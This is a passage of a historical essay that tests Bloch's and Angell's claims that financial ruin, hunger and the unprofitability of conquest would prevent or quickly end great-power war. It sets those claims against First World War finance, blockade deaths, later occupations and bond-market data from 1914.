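Stead doubted that lack of money would keep nations from going to war. Bankrupt nations had often fought, he said, and in 1876 Lord Derby, the British foreign secretary, had been confident that Russia's finances would keep it from attacking Turkey, but Russia attacked the next year. Bloch replied that such precedents no longer applied because modern society ran on credit. He expected securities to lose between a quarter and a half of their value when war broke out, which would make it hard for governments to raise new loans. Governments would resort to forced loans and paper money, and the daily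 cost of a soldier would soon rise from eight shillings to closer to twenty.

When war came, governments borrowed enormous sums. 1914-1918-Online's *War Finance* (2018) estimates that taxes met at most a quarter of the cost of the fighting in Britain and the United States, and between 6 and 15 per cent in Germany and Italy. In France, Russia and Austria-Hungary they met none of it, because ordinary peacetime spending already used up the revenue. Much of the rest came from lenders at home. In France, intense marketing made buying state debt a patriotic act (Baubeau 2014, *War Finance (France)*). The German public also bought war loans widely into 1918 (Gross 2014, *War Finance (Germany)*).

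Governments and banks also created money. In Germany, new local loan banks lent to state and town governments. People used the loan banks' notes as cash, and other banks held them as reserves against which they could issue more money. Austria-Hungary relaxed the rule that metal must back at least 40 per cent of its banknotes, and printed more of them. By 1916 it had further reason to print, because taxes on beer and meat brought in little. Breweries were running out of grain and butchers had less meat, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy. Here, at least, a shortage of food caused a shortage of revenue, as Bloch had described.

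Still, a government that prints its own currency can go on paying its citizens for as long as they have goods and labour to sell, though they bear the cost through higher prices. 1914-1918-Online supports Stead's view on this point, finding that states rarely stop fighting because they have run out of funds. Bloch had asked how long the people of Paris or Berlin would stand a doubling of the price of food. By 1918 prices in general were more than twice their 1913 level in Germany, more than three times in France and four times in Italy, yet the French and the Italians were still fighting.

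Foreign money was harder to raise, because no European government could print dollars. Horn (2016), in *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)*, finds that Britain had less trouble raising money at home than paying for its imports from America, especially as it was also paying for its allies' purchases there. The Allies took $16,000 million in foreign credit during the war, nearly all of it from the United States and Britain. In late November 1916 President Woodrow Wilson, who wanted a negotiated peace, had the Federal Reserve warn American banks against lending more. The bank J. P. Morgan was days away from offering a $1,500 million bond to pay for the British and French offensives of 1917. According to 1914-1918-Online, the warning brought the system of Allied borrowing close to collapse. The United States entered the war the following April, and its government then lent the money directly.

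This was the closest that lack of money came to stopping the war, and it happened to the richer side. Germany had raised only $35 million in private credit in New York before 1917, so it had much less credit there to lose.

### Bread

Bloch calculated how long each country would be without bread if it had to live on its own wheat, barley and rye. On 1894–95 figures, Britain would go short for 274 days of the year, Germany for 102, Italy for 75, France for 36 and Austria for 7. He expected war to make Germany's shortage worse, because the call-up would take at least half the able-bodied men from the fields.

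Britain had by far the largest gap between the food it grew and the food it needed, but it never came close to famine because its navy and merchant ships kept bringing food in. German submarines threatened this supply in April 1917, when the Allies and neutrals lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping, but convoys then reduced the losses. Germany went hungry although it grew a much larger share of its own grain. Control of the sea mattered more than the size of the gap. Bloch partly foresaw this. He allowed that the British fleet might keep the country fed, although he thought a single enemy cruiser on a trade route would raise food prices.

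The British navy stopped ships bound for Germany, and from March 1915 Britain claimed the right to stop all German trade, including food. Goods still reached Germany through the Netherlands and Scandinavia until Britain began pressing these neutral countries harder in 1916. German farms were also producing less, because the army had taken men and horses, imports of nitrate fertiliser had ended, and most of the nitrogen compounds made in German factories went into explosives. The 1916 potato crop was about half that of the year before, and townspeople lived largely on turnips that winter. By the summer of 1917 the official ration in the cities supplied only about 1,000 calories a day, though people with money or something to barter found more on the black market.

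*Science and the Great War*, a British work written during the war, records that German scientists studied the danger of hunger and reported on it in December 1914. They pointed out that pigs ate food that people could eat, and in the spring of 1915 farmers slaughtered pigs by the million. This left the country with less fat and manure. The government also capped the price of grain before it capped the price of meat, so farmers fed grain to their remaining animals. Historians therefore disagree about how much of the hunger to blame on the blockade and how much on German policy.

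They also disagree about the deaths. In December 1918 the German Health Office attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade, and a 1928 study reduced this to 424,000. Both figures are estimates of civilian deaths above the peacetime level. Few of these people starved outright. Most died of tuberculosis, pneumonia and other diseases that kill underfed people more easily, so the total depends on the death rate expected without a blockade and on how one counts the influenza deaths of 1918. The Health Office had a motive to choose a high number, since Germany wanted the Allies to lift the blockade, which they had kept up after the armistice. The economic historian Avner Offer has argued that most Germans were hungry and miserable but did not starve. The lower figure is probably safer.

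For Austria-Hungary, where the records are poorer, a common estimate is 467,000. In Bloch's table, Austria was short of bread for only one week in the year. In 1914 the Russians overran Galicia, which had grown much of Austria's grain. Hungary, which had its own government, kept most of its surplus for its own people and the army. When the authorities cut the flour ration in January 1918, hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike in Vienna, Budapest and other cities.

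### The order of collapse

Bloch's worst mistake was about his own country, Russia, which he expected to endure a long war better than any other. Russia exported four million tons of grain a year, which Russians could eat during a war. He estimated that the army would take only 17 per cent of the peasants, and that the rest could make up for their absence by working on Sundays. He wrote that Russia could fight a defensive war for years and did not face the revolutions that threatened other states. But he warned that Russia would lose these advantages if it attacked, and that a poor farming country would take a long time to recover.

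Russia collapsed first. Its grain stayed in the country, as he had predicted, but too little reached the cities. The railways could not carry enough food while also supplying the army. Factories that had made cloth and tools for the villages now made shells, so peasants had little reason to sell their grain for roubles that bought less every month. On 8 March 1917, women demanding bread joined striking workers in the streets of Petrograd (St Petersburg until 1914). Much of the garrison mutinied four days later, and Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March. The new government continued the war. The Bolsheviks, who promised peace and bread, overthrew it in November and agreed an armistice with Germany in December.

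Bloch knew enough to make a better forecast. He had told Stead that even if Germany or Russia had enough food, it would be hard to move it to the industrial centres once the army had taken over the railways. Yet he judged Russia's endurance mainly by its harvests. A country where most people grew their own food could feed itself easily in peacetime, but for the same reason it had fewer railways and a weaker administration to feed its capital in a war.

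The German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell in the autumn of 1918, and hunger was only part of the reason. On 29 September, after seven weeks of retreat in the west, the German high command told the Kaiser that the country needed an armistice. A month later the admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle, and the sailors mutinied. The revolt spread from Kiel to Berlin, and Wilhelm II lost his throne on 9 November. The revolution cannot have caused the defeat, because the generals had asked for an armistice before it began. Hunger had weakened the army, however. During the spring offensive, German soldiers had stopped to loot British food stores instead of advancing.

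Austria-Hungary broke up in the last days of October, as its army in Italy was collapsing. Czechs, South Slavs and Hungarians set up their own governments, and Emperor Charles gave up his part in state affairs on 11 November. Nationalists contributed more to the collapse than socialists, whom Bloch had expected to overthrow hungry states.

Three of the six great powers had lost their regimes by the end of the war, and Italy's parliamentary system gave way to Mussolini in 1922. Britain and France kept their regimes, so Bloch was wrong that even victory would break up a society. The winners still suffered heavy losses. More than two million soldiers from France and the British Empire died. Britain, France and Germany together lost over $12 billion of foreign assets, more than a third of what they had built up in the nineteenth century. In France, 1.5 million investors, most of them middle-class,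 held Russian bonds when the Bolsheviks repudiated the Tsar's debts in January 1918.

### Why the others held out

In April 1916 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, ran an article on Bloch's forecasts headed *Are They Coming True?* It reprinted a passage in which he said that Germany could not hope to take Paris in less than two years, and would be completely exhausted economically long before then. When the article appeared, Germany had been at war for almost 21 months, and it fought for another 30.

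Bloch had assumed that a modern economy would stop when war cut it off from its markets, but governments took over much of the economy. In August 1914 the German war ministry set up an office to decide which factories should get scarce metals, cotton and rubber. Chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and without this process Germany would have run out of explosives. Germany began rationing bread early in 1915. Women, teenagers and prisoners of war took on farm and factory work, and people made coffee from acorns and cloth from paper. Britain paid farmers to plough up pasture and in 1918 rationed meat and fats. British output grew by about 7 per cent over the war while Germany's shrank by about 27 per cent, but both states could keep armies in the field because they left civilians with less.

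Bloch had foreseen some of this. He expected governments to regulate prices and support soldiers' families, and put the cost of the family payments at nearly £200,000 a day. But he treated these measures as another burden on the state, and worried about how a government could withdraw them after the war. He did not consider that they might help people endure a long war.

Bloch also thought that modern Europeans were more nervous than their forefathers and less able to bear hardship, but he offered little evidence for this. In 1914 most people in each country believed that someone had attacked them or was about to. Many put up with short rations as long as their neighbours had them too, and protests often broke out over food that the rich could still buy. Censors and military courts dealt with some of the discontent. Bloch had expected the credit system to force governments to make peace,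 but war bonds gave millions of savers a stake in winning and so another reason to go on. Oxford University Department for Continuing Education's *Total war* explains that those who bought the bonds were gambling on victory.

### Costs that came late

Bloch thought that statesmen would at least consider hunger when deciding when to go to war. He said that no great war would begin before the harvest was in, and none would follow a bad one. He also told Stead that as long as no country was hurriedly buying grain, one could regard threats of war with "comparative equanimity". The war of 1914 did begin at harvest time, and Austria-Hungary had postponed its ultimatum to Serbia partly because many of its soldiers were on harvest leave, but this delayed the crisis by a few weeks at most. Germany had not built up a large grain reserve, so anyone who relied on Bloch's warning sign that July would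 have felt safe.

Bloch was largely right that the war would be ruinous, though it harmed the winners less than he expected. He was wrong about how soon ruin would stop the fighting. The Russian monarchy lasted 31 months into the war and the German one 51, and by then most of the damage was done. This weakens the claim that the prospect of ruin would restrain governments, because a government is less likely to avoid a war over harm that will come years later and fall mainly on other people. Soldiers and people queuing for bread suffered first. Germans who had lent their savings to the state lost them after the war, when hyperinflation made their bonds worthless. Gross blames the hyperinflation on reparations and post-war policy as well as on Germany's risky financing of the war.

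Some of the men who chose war suffered for it themselves. Wilhelm II spent the rest of his life in exile, and the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II and his family in July 1918. But Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary, who had declared war on Serbia, was still on the throne when he died in November 1916 at the age of 86, and his great-nephew Charles lost it. Even a ruler who believed everything Bloch wrote would have had to weigh a revolution that might come in a few years against dangers his generals and ministers called immediate.

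## Whether conquest could pay

Bloch tried to work out the price of a great-power war, while Angell asked what the winner would get for it. Angell's futility claim rests on four premises:

1. Most wealth in a modern economy rests on credit and contract. A share, a bank deposit or a merchant's bill is worth something only while people expect others to pay what they owe.
2. A conqueror who confiscates such property destroys that expectation. Banks in every capital lend to one another, so the collapse spreads to his own country and costs it more than he took.
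3. A conqueror who respects property leaves the wealth with the people who already owned it.
4. Annexation therefore adds territory to the victor's state without enriching its citizens.

The second and third premises give the conqueror two choices, and the argument works only if he has no other. But an occupier might leave the farms and factories with their owners and take a large part of what they produce each year, by taxing them or by making their government pay. Angell dismissed this possibility in one sentence, writing that every civilised state spends a territory's revenue on that territory, and that modern governments have no known way to take wealth from one population and pass it to another at a profit. Several occupiers found a way to do this after 1914.

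### Looting the Bank of England

An alarmed patriot had written to a London paper about German soldiers emptying the cellars of the Bank of England, and Angell worked out what such a raid would cause. The other English banks kept their reserves there, so depositors would rush to withdraw their money and every bank would stop paying. Merchants all over the world settled debts with bills payable in London, and those bills would become worthless. Interest rates would jump in other capitals and share prices would fall. German firms, which had grown partly on London credit, would fail along with the rest. The gold would come to a few sovereigns for each soldier, while the German commander would lose his own bank balance in Germany. German financiers would then force their government to promise to leave private property alone.

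Angell had recent evidence for this. During the American banking panic of 1907, the Bank of England had to raise its interest rate to 7 per cent, and London drew gold from seventeen countries to meet demand from New York. He also considered the reverse case, in which Britain seized Hamburg. He thought the port's bonds and shares would become worthless, the German banks that held them would fail, and so would some of those banks' creditors in London. Nobody would lend money to repair the port until Britain gave it back.

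Both stories assume that the two countries are still lending to each other when the army arrives. By the time German troops reached London, the war would already have cut German firms off from London credit. Germany would suffer most of the damage when the war began, whether or not its soldiers looted later. The second premise is therefore a reason not to start a war, but a much weaker reason to leave a bank alone after winning it.

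During the Second World War, Germany obtained almost 200 tonnes of gold that the Belgian central bank had entrusted to the Bank of France. The Vichy government handed it over, and the German central bank melted down the bars, stamped the new ones with pre-war dates and sold much of the gold to Switzerland for francs it could spend abroad. German credit did not collapse as a result. The government already controlled the country's banks and currency, and foreigners had stopped lending to it freely years before.

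Other critics attacked the first premise, saying that credit itself depends on armed force, because bankers can trust one another only where police keep robbers away. Angell answered that Europe had just as many armed men in the days of the robber barons. Robbery had declined, he argued, because trade paid better, and people set up police once they saw that disorder was ruining trade. He pointed to Argentina and Brazil, which had often defaulted on their debts a generation earlier and now paid regularly, although their armies had shrunk. Both countries had come to depend too heavily on foreign lenders to cheat them.

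Angell's argument explains why people come to want order, but not whether order would last if nobody enforced it. Bankers in the City of London had good reason to be honest, but they were also subject to courts. Governments sometimes used force to collect foreign debts, as when British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela in 1902–03. Angell allowed for exceptions among countries with no banks or industries to lose. But no court or police force had authority over the great powers, so his argument had to rely on self-interest alone.

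### Alsace-Lorraine and the price of bonds

Angell's main example for the third premise was Alsace-Lorraine. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the provinces at $330 million and said that their taxes, worth $40 million a year, now went to Germany instead of France. Angell replied that Germany had also acquired the inhabitants, who still owned everything in the provinces. They contributed $5.6 million a year to the imperial treasury, at the same rate per head as the Prussians who had conquered them, and Germany had to pay for governing and defending them. He said that Londoners would likewise be no richer if the London County Council annexed Hertfordshire.

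Angell's argument is persuasive about the ordinary German, but it leaves out much of what the German state gained from Alsace-Lorraine. The empire raised most of its money from customs and excise duties, which people in the provinces paid on top of the contribution Angell counted. About 380,000 men from the provinces also served in the German forces between 1914 and 1918.

Angell also overlooked the iron ore Germany gained in 1871. He listed the Thomas-Gilchrist process, which let steelmakers use ore containing phosphorus, among the real causes of Germany's growth, and presented it as owing nothing to the victory. But much of Germany's phosphoric ore lay in the part of Lorraine it had annexed, which by 1913 supplied about three-quarters of the ore mined in the country. Had Lorraine stayed French, German firms could have bought this ore in peacetime, so Angell could still say that annexation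 had not made a Bavarian shopkeeper any richer, but France would have stopped selling it during a war. The annexation therefore increased what the German state could mobilise for war, which governments cared about at least as much as their citizens' wealth.

Angell also compared the market prices of government bonds, each with a face value of 100. The last column shows a buyer's annual return, calculated from those prices.

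| Bond | Price | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian, paying 3 per cent | 96 | 3.1 per cent |
| German, paying 3 per cent | 82 | 3.7 per cent |
| Norwegian, paying 3½ per cent | 102 | 3.4 per cent |
| Russian, paying 3½ per cent | 81 | 4.3 per cent |

Investors wanted a higher return on the bonds of Germany and Russia, which had millions of soldiers, than on those of Belgium and Norway. Angell concluded that financiers knew a conqueror could not confiscate modern wealth, and so did not care whether a country could defend itself. He cautioned that the bond prices showed only that something other than armaments kept wealth secure, not that armies made a country poor or that disarming would make it rich.

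A bond price cannot prove even this. It reflects how reliable a debtor buyers think the government is, including how much it owes and whether its taxes will cover the interest. Russia had borrowed heavily, lost a war to Japan and been through a revolution in 1905. Germany kept issuing new bonds, partly to pay for its fleet. Both would have had to offer higher returns even if nobody had feared an invasion. Investors may also have thought that the great powers would protect Belgium, whose neutrality they had guaranteed by treaty.

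Angell replied that the people who made the point about treaties usually also called treaties waste paper, and that if the great powers' jealousy of one another could protect Belgium, it could protect Germany too. He predicted that a conqueror would have to leave the small states' property untouched, so their property was safe even though their independence was not. Belgium might disappear as a state tomorrow, he wrote, and "her wealth would remain practically unchanged".

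### Belgium under occupation

Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 and held almost all of it for four years. From December the occupation authorities made the Belgian provinces pay 40 million francs a month, and they raised this to 50 million in 1916 and 60 million in 1917. The payments totalled more than 2 billion francs. The provinces borrowed much of it from Belgian banks, so the Germans could collect tribute without seizing the banks. The German army also requisitioned horses, metals and machines.

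But Belgium produced much less than it had before the war. It had depended on importing food and raw materials and exporting manufactured goods, and the British blockade stopped most of this trade. Many workers lost their jobs, and many refused to work for the Germans, which was easier because an American-led relief commission fed the country. In October 1916 the Germans began deporting workers, about 120,000 of them, to Germany or to labour behind the front. Many still would not work, neutral governments protested, and Germany stopped the deportations to its own territory within months. It then made a one-time gain by dismantling steelworks and shipping the equipment home.

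Angell was therefore wrong to say that Belgian wealth would survive a conquest untouched. He was closer to right that an invader who interferes with a modern economy destroys its ability to produce the wealth he came to take, although the blockade caused much of the damage to Belgium's economy.

### Indemnities

Angell's critics could cite the war of 1870–71 as a strong counterexample. Germany made France pay an indemnity of $1,000 million after the war. The British statistician Robert Giffen calculated in 1872 that the war had cost France $3,500 million and left Germany with a net gain of $870 million.

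Angell replied that the money had done Germany more harm than good. The inflow of gold pushed up German prices, so German exporters lost business to the French. It also encouraged wild speculation, which ended in the crash of 1873. In 1875 the central bank in Berlin charged 4 to 6 per cent on loans, while the one in Paris charged 3. Deposits in German state savings banks fell by about a fifth between 1872 and 1877, while French deposits rose by about as much. By 1879 Bismarck was telling the German parliament that the country was "slowly bleeding to death".

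Bismarck said this while introducing a bill for protective tariffs, so he had a reason to make conditions sound bad. The crash of 1873 began in Vienna and spread to New York, and neither Austria nor the United States had received an indemnity. The French gold probably made Germany's boom bigger and its slump deeper, but it did not cause the depression.

Angell also subtracted the military cost of the victory from the indemnity. France enlarged its army after the defeat, and Germany had to keep at least 100,000 more soldiers for the next forty years. He put the cost at $1,000 million or more and concluded that it wiped out Giffen's profit. But he treated forty years of spending as if Germany had paid it all in 1872. At 4 per cent interest, roughly what Germany paid to borrow, $25 million a year for forty years was worth about $500 million at the start. This would leave Germany with a profit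 of about $370 million, before counting the lost trade, which Angell mentioned but did not estimate. His stronger argument was that the victory had given Germany an enemy it would have to guard against indefinitely, at a cost nobody could limit in advance.

Japan was a clearer exception. In 1895 it made China pay 230 million taels of silver, more than the war had cost, and used the money to build warships and put its currency on the gold standard. Its victory over Russia in 1905 brought no indemnity. When a correspondent asked Angell whether Japan had gained nothing by beating Russia, he replied that taxes now took nearly a third of the average Japanese income.

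The Allies tried to extract payment on a much larger scale after 1919. In 1921 they set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks, though they expected to collect only about 50 billion. By the time payments ended in 1932, Germany had paid about 20 billion, some of it in coal, ships and other goods.

Angell had seen part of the difficulty in the history of the French indemnity. A country can make large foreign payments only by selling more abroad than it buys, and the countries demanding reparations did not want large imports of German goods. British miners lost export markets to the coal that Germany delivered to France and Italy as reparations. From 1924 Germany borrowed heavily from American investors, which helped it keep up the payments. It defaulted on much of this debt in the 1930s, so American bondholders paid a large part of the reparations.

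Reparations are a poor test of what force can extract, because the Allies used very little force to collect them for most of the period. The exception began in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. Miners and railwaymen refused to work, and the German government printed money to support them until the currency collapsed. The government gave up in September. The occupiers then ran the railways and took the coal, and the historian Sally Marks put their net receipts at nearly 900 million gold marks.

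France could not sustain its occupation of the Ruhr. Investors sold the franc in early 1924, and the French government needed a loan from J. P. Morgan to steady it, just as Britain and the United States were pressing for a settlement. France soon agreed to leave. It had lost credit much as Angell had described for a conqueror, because, unlike Germany in 1940, it still depended on foreign lenders.

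### France, 1940–44

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) compared the German occupations of both world wars with the occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by crushing opposition and compelling the defeated to cooperate. He found that educated, patriotic populations often yielded more than poor ones, though many people had assumed they would be the hardest to exploit.

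An occupier can coerce city people by withholding wages, ration cards and electricity, and can use a modern state's existing tax offices and police to collect what it demands. Peasants are harder to exploit because they can hide their grain. German and Austro-Hungarian troops occupied Ukraine in 1918 expecting to collect a million tons of grain, but they got only a small fraction of that.

Germany used the French state to extract wealth from France. The armistice of June 1940 required France to pay for the German troops on its soil, and Germany set the charge far above what the troops cost. It also fixed an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germans. The French government taxed, borrowed and printed money to pay, and the Germans spent the money on French goods. Germany thus took what French property produced while most owners kept the property itself. Angell had said that modern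 governments had no process for doing this.

According to a study by the economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White, reported in the Wilson Quarterly (2008), France paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and the occupiers looted billions more. The payments were equivalent to 55.5 per cent of French economic output in 1943. Fewer than 40,000 Germans, unfit or too old for the front, were enough to keep control. In *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, White attributes the steady flow of payments to the collaboration of most of the remaining French elite and the passivity of most other people.

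An accountant once made a similar case to Angell, saying that the Germans would put the British to work "under the rifle and lash" and keep the profits. Angell answered that railways and mills make profits only because people travel and buy clothes, so a population on slave rations would earn its masters no dividends. This is a good argument if the invader wants dividends. But in 1943 Germany wanted food, trucks and labour for its war, and it could use these whether or not Parisians had any money left to spend.

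Liberman thought a conquered industrial country was worth, at a conservative estimate, half as much economically as a committed ally. By that estimate, if Germany could mobilise a given share of its own output for war, it could expect to get at least half that share of an occupied country's output.

The French figures need some care, though, because output had fallen well below its pre-war level by 1943, so Germany was taking a large share of a shrinking economy. Factories wore out their machines without replacing them. When Germany began conscripting Frenchmen to work in its factories, many fled, and some joined the resistance. Four years of occupation is also too short to show how long a country would put up with such treatment, although the Soviet Union held Eastern Europe for more than forty.

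In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. None of these was an advanced industrial economy with a government willing to collaborate, so they do not contradict Liberman. But they are a fair sample of the places where armies were fighting in the 1990s, and most had little for an occupier to take.

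### Can a conqueror seize knowledge?

The political scientist Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), argued that the economy has changed since Liberman's cases. Multinational companies now divide production of a single product among many countries. An invader who captured one of those countries might get an assembly plant without the parts, designs or customers it depends on, and the companies could invest elsewhere next time. The most valuable workers are also hard to coerce, because an occupier could not easily tell whether a chip designer, for example, was doing her best work. Output was easier to check in a French factory in 1943, where a German inspector could count the engines leaving the plant.

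Angell had made an early version of this argument. He imagined a German firm selling film projectors to a suburb of Glasgow, which lived by selling tools to ranchers in Argentina, who lived by selling wheat to boilermakers in Newcastle. An army that seized the suburb would control only one part of a long chain. In 1910 this was a weak argument that conquest would not pay, because coal, steel and grain were so useful to a government at war. The argument is stronger where wealth consists mainly of software and scientific research.

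Brooks's case is still mostly inference, because nobody has conquered an advanced knowledge economy since he wrote. It applies only to the richest countries, since oil wells, mines and farmland cannot be moved out of a conqueror's reach. A government might also invade to keep a factory out of a rival's hands, and could then consider the invasion a success even if the factory never worked again.

### Gains other than money

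In 1912 Mahan criticized the book on different grounds. According to The Spectator (1912), he argued that successful wars sometimes do bring financial gain, but that few wars are fought for it anyway. His example was the American Civil War, in which the two sides fought over the Union and slavery. The Spectator had cited the same war in its review of the book two years earlier, arguing that nations, like individuals, fight because they are angry or to defend what they believe to be their rights. FPRI (2016) quotes Mahan as saying that the whole conception of the book was itself an illusion.

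The occupations of the two world wars support Mahan on the first point. On the second, Angell could reply that Mahan's own school had raised the subject of money by justifying large fleets as a means to commercial advantage, in the sequence "markets, control, navy, bases". Angell was testing whether the fleets delivered that advantage. On ideals, he argued that moral and religious disputes now divided the citizens of each country among themselves, so one country could not settle them by defeating another.

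The Civil War fits this answer badly. It split a single country, but largely along a border, with an army on each side. Although more than 600,000 people died, the North got what it had fought for, and its victory ended both slavery and secession.

Angell presented his case to the officers of the Royal United Services Institution in an address he printed in *The Foundations of International Polity* (1914). General Sir Edmund Barrow replied in the institution's journal on 1 July 1914, four weeks before the war. His article, *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (1914), disputed the claim that military power had become futile.

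Angell had written that armies and navies could neither destroy a rival's trade nor capture it. During the war, the British blockade did destroy most of Germany's overseas trade. But Angell was largely right that force could not capture trade, since American and Japanese firms picked up many of the customers that German and British exporters had lost.

### Counting the cost of the war

In May 1915, the economist J. H. Jones put the matter better than Angell had. He wrote in the preface to *The Economics of War and Conquest* that a war of conquest might bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the war would cost. He complained that Angell had obscured this safe claim with others that were false or impossible to prove.

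The reparations support Jones's view. Germany paid the equivalent of about $5,000 million, roughly 3 per cent of the approximately $147,000 million the winners had spent on the war. No occupation has produced enough to cover a cost of that size, so conquest seldom pays for a whole nation after a long war between great powers. But Angell's third premise, as he stated it, is false, because an occupier can take a great deal from a modern economy while its people keep working and its owners keep legal title to their property.

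The length of the war therefore matters much more than Angell allowed. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, with fewer than 50,000 German dead. If the fighting had stopped there, the occupation would probably have repaid the campaign many times over. But Britain fought on, Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, and the French payments went into a war that left Germany in ruins. Angell's conclusion holds best for a war as long and expensive as the one Bloch predicted. A general who promised his government a short war could accept Angell's whole argument about credit and still expect a profit.

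## Trade and credit as a brake on war

Even if conquest were profitable, a government might keep the peace because war would cut it off from its customers, suppliers and lenders. Cobden made this argument decades before Angell, who used it alongside his own and wrote of "the delicate interdependence of international finance". Loot and tribute matter only to a victor, whereas interdependence has to deter governments before the fighting starts, through the losses each side expects from war.

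Trade and credit could hold a government back from war in three ways. Ministers might fear that their country would lose revenue, jobs and supplies. Merchants and bankers might fear for their own businesses and press ministers to settle the dispute. Financiers might refuse to lend the money needed to start a war.

### "The bankers will not find the money"

The boldest version of the third idea came from David Starr Jordan, a fish biologist and the president of Stanford University. According to The Harvard Crimson's *War Has Caused Decline* (1910), he told a Harvard audience that Europe owed $26 billion in war debt and that bondholders controlled it. Jordan (1913), in *War and Waste*, went further, declaring that the great European war would never come. He cited the French professor Charles Richet's estimate that seven countries would put 21 million men in the field at a cost of $50 million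 a day. He wrote that all the banks and vaults of Europe held only seven or eight billion dollars in coin and bullion, and concluded that "the bankers will not find the money for such a fight".

Jordan allowed for accidents, writing that "some half-crazed arch-duke or some harassed minister of state" might start a European war. But in March 1914 he still said, in a Melbourne address reported in a newspaper held by Papers Past, that there was no money for a great war and that people's interests were too interlocked for one. That month, The Spectator's *A Peace Boanerges* (1914) called his work a good cause damaged by exaggeration.

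Jordan's mistake was to compare the cost of a war with the stock of gold. The war cost more than twice as much a day as he had expected, but governments paid for most of it with domestic loans and paper money. Foreign lenders did not threaten to stop the war until late 1916.

### What the powers stood to lose

The fear of losing trade should have been strong in 1914. In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) calculated what share of each country's foreign trade in 1913 was with each of the others.

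| Trading partners | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0 per cent | 11.8 per cent |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3 per cent | 37.0 per cent |
| France and Germany | 11.7 per cent | 7.0 per cent |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

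Germany did nearly a third of its trade with Britain, France and Russia, and went to war with all three between 1 and 4 August 1914. Its trade with Russia and its trade with Britain were the two largest trading relationships among the European powers. Russia did almost half of its trade with Germany and Austria-Hungary.

On 31 July 1914 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the French ambassador in London that Britain might have to stand aside to prevent a complete collapse of European credit. But three days later he told the House of Commons that if Britain fought, it would "suffer but little more than we shall suffer even if we stand aside". Britain's best customers were already at war with one another, so it would lose much of its trade either way. Trade deters a government from war only to the extent that it would lose more by fighting than by staying out, and this difference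 shrinks once other countries are at war.

### The bankers' advice

Bankers pressed for peace. The Hamburg banker Max Warburg recalled that, a week before the assassination at Sarajevo, the Kaiser wondered aloud to him whether it would be better to attack before Russia finished rearming. Warburg said he replied that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. In London, the governor of the Bank of England told David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, that the City was totally opposed to intervention. Lord Rothschild tried to get *The Times* to soften its articles in favour of war, but the editors took this as a reason to print more of them.

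Financial pressure may have worked once before. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to challenge French control there. French banks withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, and share prices fell heavily. German financiers asked their government to reduce the tension, and it backed down. Gartzke and Lupu treat this as strong evidence that finance helped keep the peace, but the historian they cite, L. C. F. Turner, gave two other reasons for Germany's retreat. The German navy was too weak to face France with Britain behind it, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia cared much about Morocco. Over the next three years the German central bank built up its gold reserve, so the government was less exposed to the same pressure in 1914.

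In 1914 ministers told one another about the City's views, and several shared its fears. But bankers had no vote in the cabinet. They could say what a war would cost, but not whether Britain could safely let Germany defeat France, the question Grey thought more important.

### How late the markets noticed

Most bankers had also expected the crisis to pass. According to Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014), Rothschild thought the trouble in the Balkans would blow over. In *Earning from History?*, Ferguson (2008) tested how common this view was by following government bond yields through June and July 1914. A yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when nervous investors sell.

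| | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bonds | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| French bonds | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| German bonds | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russian bonds | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austrian bonds | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

A Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Nearly three weeks later, British bonds cost slightly more than before the murder, and only Austrian bonds had fallen much. Ferguson found no mention in *The Times* of a financial risk from the crisis until 22 July, when a report appeared on page 19.

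Investors knew war would be expensive. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes *The Economist* as saying that a major war would obviously force governments to borrow heavily and drive up interest rates. But investors had become used to crises that ended in a conference. In a later version of the same research, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

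Ferguson overestimates how much investors knew when he infers from their failure to foresee the war that it cannot have been highly probable. The Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary his support on 5 July, and Vienna kept its ultimatum to Serbia secret until the evening of 23 July. Investors could not price in a decision that governments were hiding from them. The early fall in Austrian bonds suggests that somebody in Vienna had an idea of what was coming.

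The delay also matters for a fourth way markets might prevent war. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argue that financial markets let governments show they are serious without fighting. When a government makes threats, investors who are free to leave will withdraw their money. If the government persists, its rival can infer that the threat is not a bluff and offer better terms. In July 1914 most prices barely moved until after the ultimatum, and the exchanges began to close on 27 July. Governments therefore learned very little from markets while there was still time to bargain.

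### The panic of July and August

When investors did react, the result was worse than an ordinary crash. Much of the world's trade was financed with bills of exchange, which were promises to pay in London in a few months. A London merchant bank guaranteed each bill for a fee, and other firms bought it as a safe investment. In the last week of July, customers on the Continent stopped sending money. The merchant banks now owed sums they could not collect, and the firms holding the bills could not be sure of payment. The large banks called in their loans to these firms and to stockbrokers, who had to sell shares to repay them. Share prices fell, which ruined others who had borrowed against their shares.

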